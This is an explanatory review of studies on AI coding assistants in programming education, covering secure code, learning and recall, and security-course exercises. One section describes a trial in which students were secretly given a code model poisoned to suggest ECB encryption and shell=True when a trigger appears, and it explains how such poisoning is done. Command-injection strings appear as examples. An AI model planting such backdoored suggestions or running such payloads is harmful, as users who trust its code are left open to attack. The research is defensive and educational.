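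The effect of the assistant itself is much less certain. Perry and colleagues found some evidence of harm, Sandoval and colleagues found little difference, and Asare and colleagues had too few participants to tell. Yardim and colleagues didn't test it directly, because students in every group could use an assistant. Seven of the 11 students who weren't instructed to use AI used it anyway. One of them opened ChatGPT on a personal tablet, apparently worried that the study might not allow it.

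Small groups limit all of these studies. In a group of five, one student changes the result by 20 percentage points, and in the group of 14 who worked without Codex, each person changes it by about seven. If an assistant really reduced the share of secure answers from 50% to 36%, as in the database task, a researcher would need about 190 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Few university departments could recruit that many people for a two-hour programming session, and even fewer could for an eight-hour one.

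Dropping out is another problem, especially in longer experiments. Random assignment makes groups comparable at the start, but they may not stay comparable if people drop out, because researchers can only score the code that people hand in. Sandoval and colleagues lost nearly half of their students, and 13 of the 21 in the password study never got the storage working. Researchers could reduce this problem by giving students a program that already stores user data and asking them to change only the password function.

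The models have also changed a great deal since the student sessions, which took place in 2023, before coding agents were common and more than two years before the paper appeared. A current agent could probably have fixed the BCrypt import by itself, and then the student would have had no reason to ask for a weaker hash. The benchmark tests also showed that newer agents respond better to a general request for secure code.

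Yardim and colleagues argue that people's habits may change more slowly than the tools. Before ChatGPT existed, researchers had already found that developers rarely protected passwords unless told to, and the freelancers behaved much the same way in 2024. But if assistants start hashing passwords by default, a student who forgets about security would still get a safe answer, and the extra sentence in the assignment would matter less.

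## Experiments on what students learn and remember

The security experiments mostly judged the code that people handed in. To measure learning, researchers take the assistant away afterwards and test what people can do alone. A student who submits a perfect program with ChatGPT's help may be unable to explain it the next day, and may have learned less than one who struggled to a mediocre mark.

In an experiment described in *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people solved logic puzzles alone, then with the option of asking an AI for help, then alone again. In the last round, those who had asked for help got 3.42 items right per minute, compared with 3.86 for those who hadn't. Their results with the AI also overstated how well they would do without it. But people chose whether to ask, so the difference between the groups may be because weaker puzzle-solvers asked more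 often.

### Cognitive offloading

Cognitive offloading means using something outside one's head, such as a shopping list or a calculator, to save mental effort. It is usually sensible, but in a programming course the effort is often the purpose of the exercise. A student who works out why a loop stops one item too early has to picture each step, and this practice makes the same mistake easier to spot next time. If ChatGPT fixes the loop, the program is just as good, but the student misses the practice.

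How much a tool harms learning depends on what the student asks it to do. Asking for the exact name of a function probably does little harm, but having the tool plan the whole program removes most of what the exercise was meant to teach.

### Three C functions and a memory quiz

In *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT*, Bergh, Vassar and two colleagues (2026) tested ChatGPT's effect on beginners at the University of New South Wales in Sydney. They recruited 59 computer science students who were taking their first programming course or had recently finished it, and analysed the results of 55. The students had 30 minutes to complete three functions in C, each harder than the last. One group used ChatGPT with the GPT-4.5 model, and the other could search Google with its AI features switched off. The researchers assigned students to the groups at random, apart from balancing the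 numbers of men and women.

Automatic tests marked the code. The students then answered ten questions from memory, some about general programming and some about details of their own solutions. They answered the same questions again 48 hours later. Three people marked each answer without knowing which group it came from.

| Measure | ChatGPT (29 students) | Web search (26 students) |
|---|---|---|
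| Score for the code | 89% | 69% |
| Recall immediately afterwards | 41% | 53% |
| Recall after 48 hours | 39% | 52% |
| Share of the code that felt like their own | 45% | 81% |
| Average time on the three tasks | 16.4 minutes | 24.1 minutes |

The gap in recall was 12 percentage points at the end of the session and 13 points two days later, so the two groups forgot at about the same rate. The ChatGPT users remembered less because they took in less while they were working.

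For one question, the students had to recall a line of code they had submitted. Immediately afterwards, 22 of the 26 web searchers could do this accurately, compared with 14 of the 29 ChatGPT users. Two days later, 12 ChatGPT users and one web searcher could not recall even part of a line.

Unsurprisingly, people remember code better when they wrote it themselves, and forgetting a particular line does not make somebody a worse programmer. The ChatGPT users remembered less about the work, but the experiment did not test whether they would have done worse on a new program, because the students never had to write a fourth function alone.

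The web searchers also spent more time with the material, averaging 11.4 minutes on the hardest function against 5.9 for the ChatGPT users, three of whom finished it in under a minute. Bergh and Vassar did not adjust the recall scores for time, because saving time is one of the things ChatGPT does. This is the right choice for measuring the tool's overall effect, but it leaves unclear why the ChatGPT users remembered less. If they had spent the eight minutes they saved studying the finished code, they might have remembered as much as the others.

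The students' ratings of their own effort are consistent with offloading. Both groups reported similar effort on the first function, but as the work got harder, reported effort rose more among the web searchers. The two groups did not clearly differ in how difficult they found the tasks. Eye-tracking and heart-rate data were inconclusive, partly because most of the heart readings were unusable.

In the ChatGPT group, 15 students pasted in the instructions or starter code and accepted the answer, while 14 wrote the code themselves and used ChatGPT only to check or debug it. The researchers had not planned to compare these two kinds of user and did not report separate recall scores for them, so the group's average of 41% may hide a large difference.

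The researchers excluded four of the 59 students, a small loss. One never used ChatGPT, and three did not attempt the last function. One of those three had asked ChatGPT to act as a tutor and give hints instead of solutions, and the conversation kept repeating itself until time ran out. A grant from Google.org, Google's charitable arm, helped pay the participants, which is relevant because the comparison group used Google's search engine.

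### Whose code is it?

The groups differed even more in their sense of ownership than in their recall. When asked how they would credit the code if they published it, half of the web searchers called themselves the sole developer, compared with two of the 29 ChatGPT users. Eleven ChatGPT users named ChatGPT as an equal or the main developer. These answers reflect how students felt about their work and don't determine who owns the copyright.

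Bergh and Vassar treat low ownership as a drawback of using the assistant, but many students who reported it may have been accurate, because a student who pasted in the task and accepted the result did not write most of the code. Teachers should perhaps worry more about a student who did this and still claimed all of the code as their own. Feeling less ownership could make students less willing to maintain or defend their programs, though the experiment did not test this. The researchers also caution that low recall and low ownership probably both occur because students are less involved in the work, so they should not be counted as separate harms.

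### Learning an unfamiliar library

*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) describes a similar experiment with 52 professional and freelance developers who had never used Trio, a Python library that lets a program do several jobs at once. They had up to 35 minutes for two tasks, one of which was to write a timer that prints each passing second while other functions run. Everyone could search the web, and half could also ask a GPT-4o assistant that could see their code and write complete solutions. Everyone then took a quiz on Trio without AI.

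Quiz scores averaged 50% with the assistant and 67% without it, according to Anthropic, which employs Tamkin and funded Shen's fellowship. The difference was statistically significant (p = 0.01). The paper also gives the gap as 17%, but the 4.15 points it reports on a 27-point quiz come to about 15%.

The assistant did not save a significant amount of time, partly because some people spent up to 11 minutes writing questions to it. Less time on the task is therefore a weaker explanation here than in the Sydney experiment, though the group with AI spent less of their time actively coding.

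The median developer without AI ran into three errors, compared with one for those with AI. Many of the errors involved Trio concepts that later appeared in the quiz, and the largest gap in scores was on questions about finding faults. Shen and Tamkin think people learned by fixing their own errors. This is plausible, but they did not plan the breakdown by question type in advance.

They also watched the screen recordings and sorted most of the people with AI into six styles of use:

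| Style of use | People | Average quiz score | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had the AI write code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 86% | 24 minutes |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 68% | 24 minutes |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 65% | 22 minutes |
| Had the AI write everything | 4 | 39% | 19.5 minutes |
| Began with questions, then handed over the work | 4 | 35% | 22 minutes |
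| Repeatedly had the AI fix or check the code | 4 | 24% | 31 minutes |

People who asked only about concepts scored about as well as the group without AI. However, the 86% comes from two people, and participants chose how to use the AI. Developers who were more curious about Trio may have asked more questions and may have done well anyway. Copying the AI's code out by hand took longer than pasting it but led to similar quiz scores.

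*Mitigating "Epistemic Debt" in Generative AI-Scaffolded Novice Programming using Metacognitive Scripts* (2026) offers better evidence about style of use because the researchers assigned it. Two groups of novices had the same model and task, but one group had to explain the generated code while building the program. Both groups' programs worked equally well at first. When the students later had to repair them, the group that had explained the code had a success rate 38 percentage points higher.

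Anthropic sells coding assistants, so it has a commercial interest in how people understand these results. However, the main finding is not good publicity for them, and Shen and Tamkin registered their plan before the main experiment. They mention the learning modes that Anthropic and OpenAI offer, but did not test them.

The developers were paid a flat fee and told to finish as quickly as possible. They had little reason to learn more about Trio than the tasks required, whereas a student with an exam coming up might use the same assistant more carefully.

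### Studies that found no loss

Other experiments have found no harm to learning, or even a benefit. In the largest recent one in programming, 275 students at the Technical University of Munich spent 90 minutes working on a program that splits a sum between several simultaneous processes. One group had ChatGPT, another had no AI, and the third had Iris, the university's own AI tutor (an assistant that a course sets up to guide students with hints and questions instead of full solutions). According to Iris' *Study Results*, the average exercise score was 72% with ChatGPT, 58% with Iris and 30% without AI. But all three groups improved on a knowledge test, with no significant difference between them.

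Each group had about 90 students, so a gap as large as the one in Sydney would very likely have shown up. The Munich test measured knowledge of the topic, while the Sydney quiz also covered details of each student's own code, which may explain much of the disagreement. The Munich researchers dropped 177 of 452 participants after quality checks, and they helped make Iris.

In the trial reported in the Technical University of Munich's *The Dissociation of Performance and Learning in AI-Supported Programming Education* (2026), ChatGPT users did not learn measurably less than the other participants. This result doesn't support the paper's warning that unrestricted ChatGPT is a "comfort trap" that hides "less learning".

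The combined evidence up to 2025 also shows little overall effect on learning. Maier, Gunzenhäuser and colleagues (2026), in *A meta-analysis of the effect of generative AI on productivity and learning*, pooled ten studies of programming education with 1,069 participants. When students took the final test without AI, those who had learned with it scored 0.06 standard deviations (a measure of how widely scores vary) lower than those who had not, with a plausible range from 0.36 lower to 0.24 higher. When they could use AI in the test, they scored 0.76 standard deviations higher. The second result measures what students can do with an AI assistant, which may be useful at work but is weak evidence of what they have learned.

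Two experiments on beginners also had mixed results. *Studying the effect of AI Code Generators on Supporting Novice Learners* (2023) describes an early test of Codex. According to Bergh and Vassar's summary, Codex improved students' code but did not significantly change what they retained a week later. In *ChatGPT in Introductory Programming* (2025), two groups took turns using ChatGPT for their assignments. Their scores on concept questions did not differ significantly after the first assignment, but the group that had used ChatGPT did slightly better after the second (p = 0.046).

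The clearest benefit appeared in a study outside programming. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Contractor and Reyes (2026) had 211 undergraduates at Middlebury College in Vermont spend up to 35 minutes learning about blockchain, carbon capture or gene editing and writing an essay. Students who could use AI scored 7.2 percentage points higher on a test taken without it than the others, who averaged 56.3%. A week later they were still 3.9 points ahead, though this difference was less certain (p = 0.068).

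Students in the AI group cheated more often on the first test, which could account for roughly a fifth of their advantage on that test. No students cheated on the second test.

The design of the Middlebury experiment probably explains much of the contrast with Sydney. Both groups spent the same time learning on average, so the AI users did not finish earlier. The researchers told students that learning was the main goal and gave them a lottery ticket for each correct answer. Most AI users asked for explanations, and students with access to AI spent a smaller share of their time writing and a larger share reading and searching. The tests then covered the topic.

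In a programming exercise, the teacher usually wants students to practise writing code, so an assistant that writes it for them takes over more of the lesson. Even at Middlebury, the few students who had the AI write for them submitted better essays at first but lost this advantage when they wrote alone a week later.

Learners who control their own time may also stop too soon. ScienceAlert reports that people who studied with ChatGPT spent 3.2 hours on an assignment, compared with 5.8 hours for those without it, and did worse on a later test.

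### Why weaker students may gain least

In *The Widening Gap*, Prather, Reeves and colleagues (2024) watched 21 beginners at a small American university write a C++ program that decides whether a list contains more positive or more negative numbers. The students could use both Copilot and ChatGPT, and an eye tracker recorded where they looked. All but one finished within 35 minutes.

The stronger students used the tools to produce code they already had in mind and ignored suggestions that did not fit. Struggling students had trouble understanding the problem or judging their progress, and unhelpful suggestions sometimes made this worse. Many finished with what the researchers call an "illusion of competence", believing they had done better than they had. Students with lower grades tended to have more of the difficulties the tools introduced.

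This plausibly explains how an assistant could help strong students more, but the study could not show that the gap between students widened. It had no group without AI, only an earlier study of the same problem for comparison, and it did not test what students could do later. The gap in finished programs was very small. An assistant may widen the gap in students' skills even as their marks become more similar, and a teacher who sees only the marks would not notice.

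A later study, *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026), offers suggestive evidence from 10,419 users of Codeforces, a website for programming practice and contests, between 2018 and 2025. Among ordinary users, a practice pattern that resembled AI use was associated with slower improvement. The study found no such association among people who had competed at two elite student contests. But the researchers inferred AI use from the practice pattern, and the elite competitors differ from other users in many ways besides skill. Ordinary Codeforces users are also not necessarily weak programmers.

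*Beyond the Benefits* (2025), a review of research on harms in computing education, also concludes that AI tends to help students who are already well prepared. By contrast, Shen and Tamkin found lower average scores with AI at every experience level, though only four of their developers had less than four years of experience.

PsyPost reports that among 231 programming students in Estonia, heavier chatbot users had lower grades. Grades alone can't show whether chatbot use hurts learning, because students who are already struggling have more reason to ask for help. A better test would measure students' ability first, randomly assign some students at each ability level to use the assistant, and then compare the unaided work of those who had it with that of those who didn't.

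### From one hour to a whole degree

The Sydney, Munich and Trio experiments each gave people 90 minutes or less to work on the programs, whereas a degree lasts years and returns to the same ideas. A student who learns little about functions in one exercise will need them again the following week and may learn them then. Or the gaps may add up, because each new topic assumes that the student understood the last one. A 12-point loss on one quiz is not enough to predict which will happen, and multiplying it by the number of assignments in a degree would not give a reliable estimate of the total loss.

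Students may also behave differently when marks are at stake. An upcoming exam without AI help gives them a reason to practise alone, while a close deadline encourages them to paste the whole assignment into the tool. All of these experiments used chatbots or code completion, not coding agents. Shen and Tamkin expect agents to reduce learning further, but did not test one.

*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) explains why it is hard to measure how AI affects learning. Controlled experiments can measure what people learn, but only on a small scale. Companies' records cover huge numbers of users but do not show what those users can do alone.

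Longer studies are few and often small. Maier and colleagues pooled ten learning studies, only three of which lasted more than ten weeks, and found no sign that length changed the result. In *AI literacy over tool design* (2026), 33 master's students used either a restricted AI coach or any tools they liked for seven weeks. In both groups, students who had made their own rules about when to use AI did better, but they may have been more disciplined to begin with.

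It would be hard to keep a comparison group away from AI for a whole degree. In the first trial run of the Trio experiment, 35% of the people who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway, and about a quarter still did after a stricter warning. Varying the rules by topic within a course is more realistic. Half the class could use an assistant for the recursion homework and the other half for the sorting homework, and everyone would then answer questions on both in a supervised exam. Each student would learn one topic with AI and one without, and no one would have to give up the assistant for long.

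## Classroom trials that teach students to check generated code

Some teachers try to train students to check the code that assistants write, rather than keeping students away from these tools. Four recent trials give some idea of how well this works, but only one recorded what students did without being told to look for flaws.

### A rigged assistant in a security course

Park, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Aware but Unprepared*, secretly gave students in an undergraduate security course a poisoned model, which is one deliberately trained to suggest insecure code. Their system, Bifröst, connects the model to the code editor VS Code, which nearly all the students already used. It then scans the students' programs for flaws and sends each student a report.

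The researchers surveyed 68 students and left out seven who had never programmed with AI. All of the remaining 61 had programmed for at least two years, and 51 had completed university coursework in security. When asked about the security of AI-generated code, 31 said they distrusted it, 11 trusted it and 19 did neither. Two of the 11 said they trusted it because the code worked.

An attacker can poison a model by publishing flawed programs that the model's developers later collect as training data, or by altering a model and sharing it online. The flawed examples contain a trigger, an ordinary phrase that people are likely to use when asking for that kind of code. *Poisoned ChatGPT Finds Work for Idle Hands* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2023), an earlier study by some of the same researchers, used `AES.new`, the Python command that sets up encryption, as one trigger. The model produces flawed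 code only when a request contains the trigger, so users have little reason to suspect it.

Both teams poisoned CodeGen 6.1B, a small open model from 2022. Poisoning let Park and colleagues give every student code with the same plausible flaws. An ordinary assistant would have given some students safe code by chance.

The students wrote two short Python programs, one to encrypt and decrypt text and one to run Linux commands. The instructions did not mention security. Students described what they wanted, and the editor showed them the model's code. They could insert it with a button, edit it or write their own.

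### Encryption that leaves a pattern

AES, a standard encryption method, works on blocks of 16 bytes, and the programmer has to choose a "mode" for handling longer text. The poisoned model suggested the simplest one, electronic codebook (ECB):

```python
cipher = AES.new(key, AES.MODE_ECB)
```

ECB encrypts each block separately with the same key, so equal blocks always produce equal results. Suppose a university encrypts one block for each student's exam result (the encrypted values here are invented and shortened):

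| Student | Result | With ECB | With a safer mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Pass | 8f2c | 31d7 |
| Ben | Fail | d519 | a06e |
| Chloe | Pass | 8f2c | 5b94 |

A thief who copies the ECB column can't decrypt it, but can see that Ana and Chloe got the same result. If the thief knows that Ana passed, they also know that Chloe passed.

Safer modes add a value that changes each time. CBC combines each block with the previous encrypted block, starting from a random value. GCM uses a counter and also detects changes to the encrypted text.

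The ECB flaw is real in most settings. NIST (2023), the US standards agency, decided to limit its approval of ECB to uses that its other standards or guidance specifically allow. It also warned that modes that only hide the text, such as CBC, have their own weaknesses. A student who replaces ECB with CBC improves the program but does not make it completely secure.

### Input that becomes a command

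For the second task, the model suggested the setting `shell=True`. A shell is the program that interprets the commands people type into a terminal. OpenStack's *Use subprocess securely* explains the danger with a function that checks whether another computer responds, much like this one:

```python
def ping(address):
    return subprocess.check_output("ping -c 1 " + address, shell=True)
```

If a visitor enters `8.8.8.8; cat /etc/passwd`, the semicolon ends the first command. The shell then runs the second one, which prints a list of the computer's user accounts. This is a safer version:

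```python
def ping(address):
    return subprocess.check_output(["ping", "-c", "1", address])
```

Python now starts `ping` directly and passes it the visitor's whole text as a single address, so the semicolon has no special meaning.

### Almost everyone submitted the flaws

In the encryption task, 58 of the 61 students submitted code that used ECB, including 28 of the 31 who had said they distrusted the security of such code. In the command task, 60 of the 61 submitted code with `shell=True`.

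Park and colleagues conclude that the students had the security knowledge but did not apply it unprompted, but they did not test whether the students knew about either flaw. Someone can complete a security course without hearing of ECB or remembering what is wrong with it. The researchers could have shown students their own submissions and asked them to find the security flaw. Students who found it would probably have failed to look for it earlier, while the others would have lacked the knowledge.

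The students also had little at stake, because taking part was voluntary and did not affect their grades. A sentence asking for secure code might have helped them, as it did the freelancers in the password experiment.

### Does distrust protect students?

All three students who avoided ECB had said they distrusted the security of AI-generated code. Park and colleagues take this as a sign that a critical attitude is a "crucial first step" towards resisting insecure suggestions.

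This could easily be a coincidence, because about half of the class was distrustful. There are 35,990 ways to pick three students from 61, and 4,495 of them contain only distrustful students:

4,495 ÷ 35,990 ≈ 0.125

Even if distrust made no difference, all three students would be distrustful by chance about one time in eight. The command task adds almost no evidence, since the only student who avoided `shell=True` was one of those three.

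Judging by the server logs, knowledge seems to have mattered more. Two of the three students named CBC or GCM in their own requests, so they had ruled out ECB before they saw any code. Only the third received an ECB suggestion and replaced it, and this student later removed `shell=True` too. Similarly, in Götz and Schaad's repair tests, the assistants often fixed a flaw only when the person could name the solution.

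Distrust could still help indirectly by making students more interested in security. It is equally possible that students who know more about security become more distrustful. Either way, distrust was not enough, since 90% of the distrustful students submitted ECB.

### What a scanner's warning means

Park and colleagues counted students as accepting the insecure suggestion if two scanners, CodeQL and Bandit, found the planted flaw in their final code. This is a fairly good measure for ECB, but the danger of `shell=True` depends on where the command comes from.

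Bandit reports every call that uses `shell=True`, but rates a fixed command as low severity and a command that the program assembles from parts as high. An attacker has nothing to change in a fixed command such as `ls`. According to Python's documentation, programmers may pass trusted input directly to the shell, but must make sure that special characters in any other input are harmless.

The students had to write a function that executes Linux commands. Removing the `shell=True` setting hardly helps if a stranger can choose the whole command, because the stranger can choose a destructive one. The setting is usually harmless if only the programmer chooses the command. The result for this task therefore measures how many students kept a risky setting, and probably overstates how many wrote a vulnerable program.

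Checking by hand can also go wrong. One developer in Oh and colleagues' study kept `shell=True` but rejected any input that contained `|` or `%`, and the researchers counted the answer as secure. That filter still lets `&` through, which can also start a second command. A more reliable check would be to attack each submitted program with harmless test input and see whether an extra command runs.

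### What people do without the poisoned model

Every student in the Bifröst trial had the poisoned model, so it is unclear how many would have used ECB without it. Oh and colleagues did include a group without AI, but their 30 participants were professional developers. Ten had a poisoned tool that wrote code from a description, ten had poisoned autocomplete, and ten had no AI tool.

| Flaw in the finished code | Poisoned code generator | Poisoned autocomplete | No AI tool |
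|---|---|---|---|
| ECB mode | 80% | 30% | 11% |
| Command injection | 70% | 50% | 20% |
| SQL injection | 90% | 80% | 90% |

(The 11% is one person out of nine, because one developer did not finish the encryption task.)

The developers without AI mostly searched the web. For encryption, several found an example or official documentation that used a safe mode, and Python leaves the shell off by default. But nearly all of them still wrote code with the SQL injection flaw. The poisoned model therefore did the most damage where a web search would have led people to safe code.

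Twelve of the developers worked in cybersecurity, and they did no better than the others. The eight of them who had a poisoned tool all used an insecure encryption key. One said he was in too much of a hurry to think about security.

These results make it likely that the poisoned model caused many of the students' flaws too. However, a model that always suggests the flaw is close to the worst case. CodeGen is also far weaker than current assistants, which can discuss a security problem or fix one when asked. The trial is better evidence of how students react to a bad suggestion than of how much insecure code they submit with ordinary tools.

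### After the feedback

Each student then received a PDF report by email that pointed out the vulnerable lines and explained them. It linked to an optional survey, which repeated the earlier question about trust. The researchers could match the answers of 21 students:

| Answers from the 21 students | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Distrust the security of AI-generated code | 10 | 15 |
| Neither trust nor distrust it | 7 | 4 |
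| Trust it somewhat | 4 | 2 |
| Mention vulnerabilities or insecure code | 7 | 10 |
| Mention the model, its training data or poisoning | 1 | 4 |
| Give no specific security reason | 8 | 3 |

The shift towards distrust was statistically significant (p = 0.033) only in a one-sided test, which detects change only in the direction the researchers predicted. They say they chose this test in advance. The more common two-sided test would give a p-value of about 0.066, just short of significance. The reported statistics also imply that only 14 of the 21 participants changed their ratings, and that some of those 14 became more trusting.

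The students had just read that their own code had flaws and that the researchers had rigged the tool, so they could be expected to become warier. Some may also have given the answer they thought the researchers wanted. The trial had no second coding task, so it can't show whether they would notice ECB next time.

### The ethics of deceiving students

An ethics board approved the trial, and students could refuse to take part or withdraw. The main argument for hiding the poisoning is that students would have looked for flaws if they had known about it. The researchers wanted to see what students did unprompted, and the programs were only exercises.

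The main objection is that students reasonably expect a tool from their instructor not to mislead them. Some may have learned from it that ECB is the normal way to encrypt text. The PDF was meant to correct this, but a student who never opened the email could keep using the flawed code. Only about a third of the students gave follow-up answers that the researchers could match, although others may have read the PDF without answering.

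It would be safer to explain the deception in class, show the corrected code and turn off the poisoned model immediately. Oh and colleagues, for example, ran their model's server only during the study and put a warning on the tool's public download page. Teachers could also announce at the start of term that some exercises will contain planted flaws, without saying which ones. This would weaken the measurement by making students more suspicious, but that may be acceptable in an ordinary course.

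Park and colleagues suggest adding an instructor-led review, mainly because some students still judged code by the AI tool's reputation after receiving the feedback.

### Hunting for flaws in human and AI code

Students can also practise on code they know is flawed. In *CodeWars* (Chaudhary, Colombo and colleagues, 2026), 32 students looked for vulnerabilities in code written by people and by AI, without being told which was which. The 14 students at the University of Waikato in New Zealand had a list of flaws to look for, but the 18 at Cardiff University in Wales did not.

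The Cardiff students examined three versions of a website's login code. A student had written one, the AI model DeepSeek had generated another, and an expert had written the third as a secure example. Twelve of the 18 students thought a person had written DeepSeek's version, and ten thought AI had written the expert's. They mostly associated tidy code with AI and mistakes with people.

They also reported SQL injection and other flaws in code by the expert that was supposed to have none. On a scale from 1 (no errors) to 5 (many), they rated the expert's code 2.66 on average, slightly worse than DeepSeek's 2.43. DeepSeek's code had real weaknesses, such as no limit on repeated login attempts and no rules for password length.

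The Waikato students had to say which of three flaws each snippet contained. Besides command injection, these were buffer overflow, in which a program writes past the end of its reserved memory, and the format string flaw, in which it uses a visitor's text as a template for its output and may reveal what is in memory. This is the share of students who reported each flaw:

| Snippet and author | Command injection | Buffer overflow | Format string |
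|---|---|---|---|
| 1, Gemini | 38% | 61% | 85% |
| 2, Gemini | 70% | 53% (absent) | 53% |
| 3, human | 64% | 45% | 37% (absent) |
| 4, human | 35% (absent) | 50% | 35% |
| 5, human | 10% (absent) | 60% | 10% (absent) |

In the second snippet, the students reported a buffer overflow that wasn't there as often as they found the real format string flaw. Chaudhary and colleagues' accuracy score doesn't count false alarms, so a student who ticked every box would get 100%.

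By that score, students did better on the AI snippets (about 61%) than on the human ones (43% to 60%). But there were only two AI snippets, and Gemini had written them with deliberate flaws. The difference may come from those particular flaws rather than from who wrote the code.

The Waikato results suggest that a lack of skill also contributes to insecure submissions, because these students knew exactly what to look for and still missed many flaws. They also raised false alarms, and a student who suspects everything may waste time rewriting safe code or start to ignore warnings.

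Chaudhary and colleagues say that students improved at finding vulnerabilities. This may well be true, but they tested the students only once and had no comparison group.

### A course module at Virginia Tech

*Thinking Before Prompting* (2026) describes how Nizamani, Chandrashekar and colleagues added lessons on the risks of language models to a problem-solving course at Virginia Tech. In the second week, students learned about privacy and the limits of safety features. In the third, they read about lawsuits over chatbots and children, and built a chatbot that imitated a famous computing figure. A later lesson covered insecure generated code and prompt injection.

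At the start and end of the course, the students answered an open question about security concerns around language models. The researchers sorted the answers of 244 students by topic. By the end, fewer students said they didn't know, and more mentioned data leaks or the collection of personal information. Some named prompt injection, which nobody had mentioned at the start. One student who first answered "I'm not sure" later explained that certain prompts can get around a model's safeguards and reveal private information.

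The students clearly learned some vocabulary, and because there were 244 of them, a few unusual answers are unlikely to explain the change. But more specific answers were not always more accurate. One student wrote that a model learns from chats stored in its "cache" until somebody deletes them, which confuses temporary storage with training.

The course had no comparison group, so the students may have picked up some of this from the news or other classes. Most of the new concerns were about what people tell a model or how others misuse it. None of the topics the researchers name is specifically about vulnerabilities in generated code, even though the course covered such vulnerabilities. A student who has learned not to paste a password into ChatGPT may still submit a program that uses ECB encryption.

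### Judging add-ons for agents

Students who use coding agents also have "skills" to check, which are add-ons that give an agent new instructions and sometimes include a small program. In *An Experience Report on Teaching Students to Evaluate AI Agent Skills*, Wen, Chinn and Bai (2026) had students in two security courses at the University of Washington Tacoma decide whether to install three skills.

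In each skill the program was harmless, but the instructions or settings were risky. One skill, for example, let the agent carry out routine maintenance without asking before each action. Students first wrote down whether they would approve the skill, reject it or require changes. They then ran a scanner and reconsidered. Because they had decided first, they couldn't simply copy the scanner's verdict, although some still just reported its findings.

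When the students found nothing wrong with the program, they tended to conclude that the whole skill was safe. After the activity, 11 of the 22 students answered a survey. All 11 agreed that they could decide what should happen before somebody installs a skill, up from six before the activity.

This was a small pilot, and the researchers did not collect the worksheets, which would have shown how often students changed their decisions and whether they were right. Confidence is a poor substitute for that evidence, because in Perry and colleagues' experiment, people who had an AI assistant were more confident in their code even though it tended to be less secure.

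### The outcome nobody has tested

| Trial | Students | Knowledge or skill | Stated attitude | Behaviour when nobody mentions security |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bifröst | 61, with 21 in the follow-up | Reasons for distrust became more specific | Distrust rose | Very poor before feedback, with no second test |
| CodeWars | 32 | Tested once, with many misses and false alarms | Change not measured | Not measured |
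| Virginia Tech | 244 | Named more specific risks | Not measured | Not measured |
| Tacoma | 11 | Some described the risks more specifically | Confidence rose | Not measured |

None of these trials tested whether the teaching leads students to submit safer code later, when an assignment doesn't mention security. Students may learn the right terms and become more distrustful of generated code, but then go back to submitting any code that runs.

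A teacher could test this by giving Bifröst's feedback to a random half of a class early in the term. A few weeks later, before the other half receives the feedback, the whole class would use an ordinary assistant for an assignment with a different security risk, such as a database search. The teacher would then attack the submitted programs to see which were vulnerable. Using a different risk would show whether students had learned to check code in general or had only memorised that ECB is insecure.

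About 50 students in each group would be enough for the experiment. This would give an 80% chance of detecting an improvement if teaching raised the share of students who wrote safe code from 5% to 25%. The 5% starting point is about the same as the share who avoided ECB.

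## How students use AI help in university security courses

Unlike the assignment in the Bifröst trial, which did not mention security, assignments in security courses require students to find and fix flaws. An AI assistant that does this well can therefore do a student's homework. Teachers at the Norwegian University of Science and Technology (NTNU) tested this in 2023, soon after OpenAI released GPT-4.

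### The Norwegian exercise

More than 200 students take NTNU's software security course each year. Their teachers build a new web application, plant 20 to 30 flaws in it, and have students find as many as they can and then fix ten from a list. The 2023 application matched refugees with volunteers and contained 28 planted flaws. It was on an internal server, so GPT-4 had probably not seen it in training.

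In *Evaluating the Impact of ChatGPT on Exercises of a Software Security Course* (Li, Meland and colleagues, 2023), a teaching assistant pasted each file from an exercise into ChatGPT and asked for vulnerabilities. GPT-4 found 16 of the 28 planted vulnerabilities at first and 20 after more specific questions. It also raised three false alarms and found four real flaws that nobody had planted. Its first 16 were enough to meet the students' target of 15, which the paper describes as full marks in one place and a passing grade in another.

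The increase from 16 to 20 is less impressive because the teaching assistant had planted the flaws and knew what to ask. One question was "How about the token lifetimes, are they sufficient?" Students would have to think of that without help, although the course's testing checklist would lead them to many similar questions.

A second teaching assistant asked ChatGPT to fix the ten listed flaws, and nine of the answers were satisfactory. The tenth fix, encrypting the site's traffic, needed matching settings in seven files, and ChatGPT's version caused errors. GPT-4 had also missed some logic errors, such as a password-reset page that never checked the random code in the reset link.

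GPT-4 could process only about 8,000 tokens (word fragments) at a time, which is a few files at most. Li and colleagues considered planting more flaws that span several files, but this is unlikely to work any more because a coding agent can open every file, start the application, attack it and test its own repairs. Most of the poor security scores in the benchmark tests came from agents that were not told to consider security, but a student doing the NTNU exercise would ask the agent to look for flaws and could also give it the checklist. The number of flaws a student reports from home is therefore weak evidence of the student's own ability.

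NTNU had already reduced the stakes. From spring 2023, the exercise only qualified students for a written exam, which decided the whole course grade.

### A tutor that sees the student's screen

Unlike the NTNU test, which involved no students, *Do Hackers Dream of Electric Teachers?* (Tompkins, Wasinger et al., 2026) studied 309 of the 720 students in a security course at Arizona State University in spring 2025. The students sent 142,526 messages to SENSAI, the course's AI tutor.

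The coursework consisted mostly of capture-the-flag (CTF) challenges, in which a student breaks into a prepared system to find a hidden text string called the flag. In one challenge, a website lists the files in a folder by adding the visitor's text to the Linux command `ls -l`. A student who enters `/; cat /flag` gets the list and then the flag, because the semicolon starts a second command, as in the earlier `ping` example.

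Each student works in a separate Linux system on the platform's servers, which lets the software record what appears in the terminal and which files change. Nelson, Doupé and Shoshitaishvili (2025), in *SENSAI*, explain what the tutor does with this information. When a student asks a question, the software sends these items to the language model, which was GPT-4o during the study:

- instructions to guide the student with questions and avoid giving answers
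- the description of the challenge
- the earlier messages in the conversation
- the student's recent terminal output and latest saved file
- the new question

SENSAI's access to the terminal helps students who don't know which details matter. One learner pasted in part of a Python error message but left out the line that identified the problem. SENSAI found that line in the terminal and explained the mistake. An experienced volunteer on the course's Discord chat server had tried to help the learner and failed.

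The tutor can also mislead students. It told one learner that the platform used a "simplified syscall interface" in which the number for opening a file was 5. (A syscall is a numbered request from a program to the operating system.) The platform has no such interface. The number for opening a file is 5 on 32-bit Linux, but the course teaches 64-bit Linux, where it is 2.

SENSAI is cheap to run. In about a year, 2,742 people used it, and the model cost $1,979 in total, or about 13 cents per session.

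### Keeping the solutions from students

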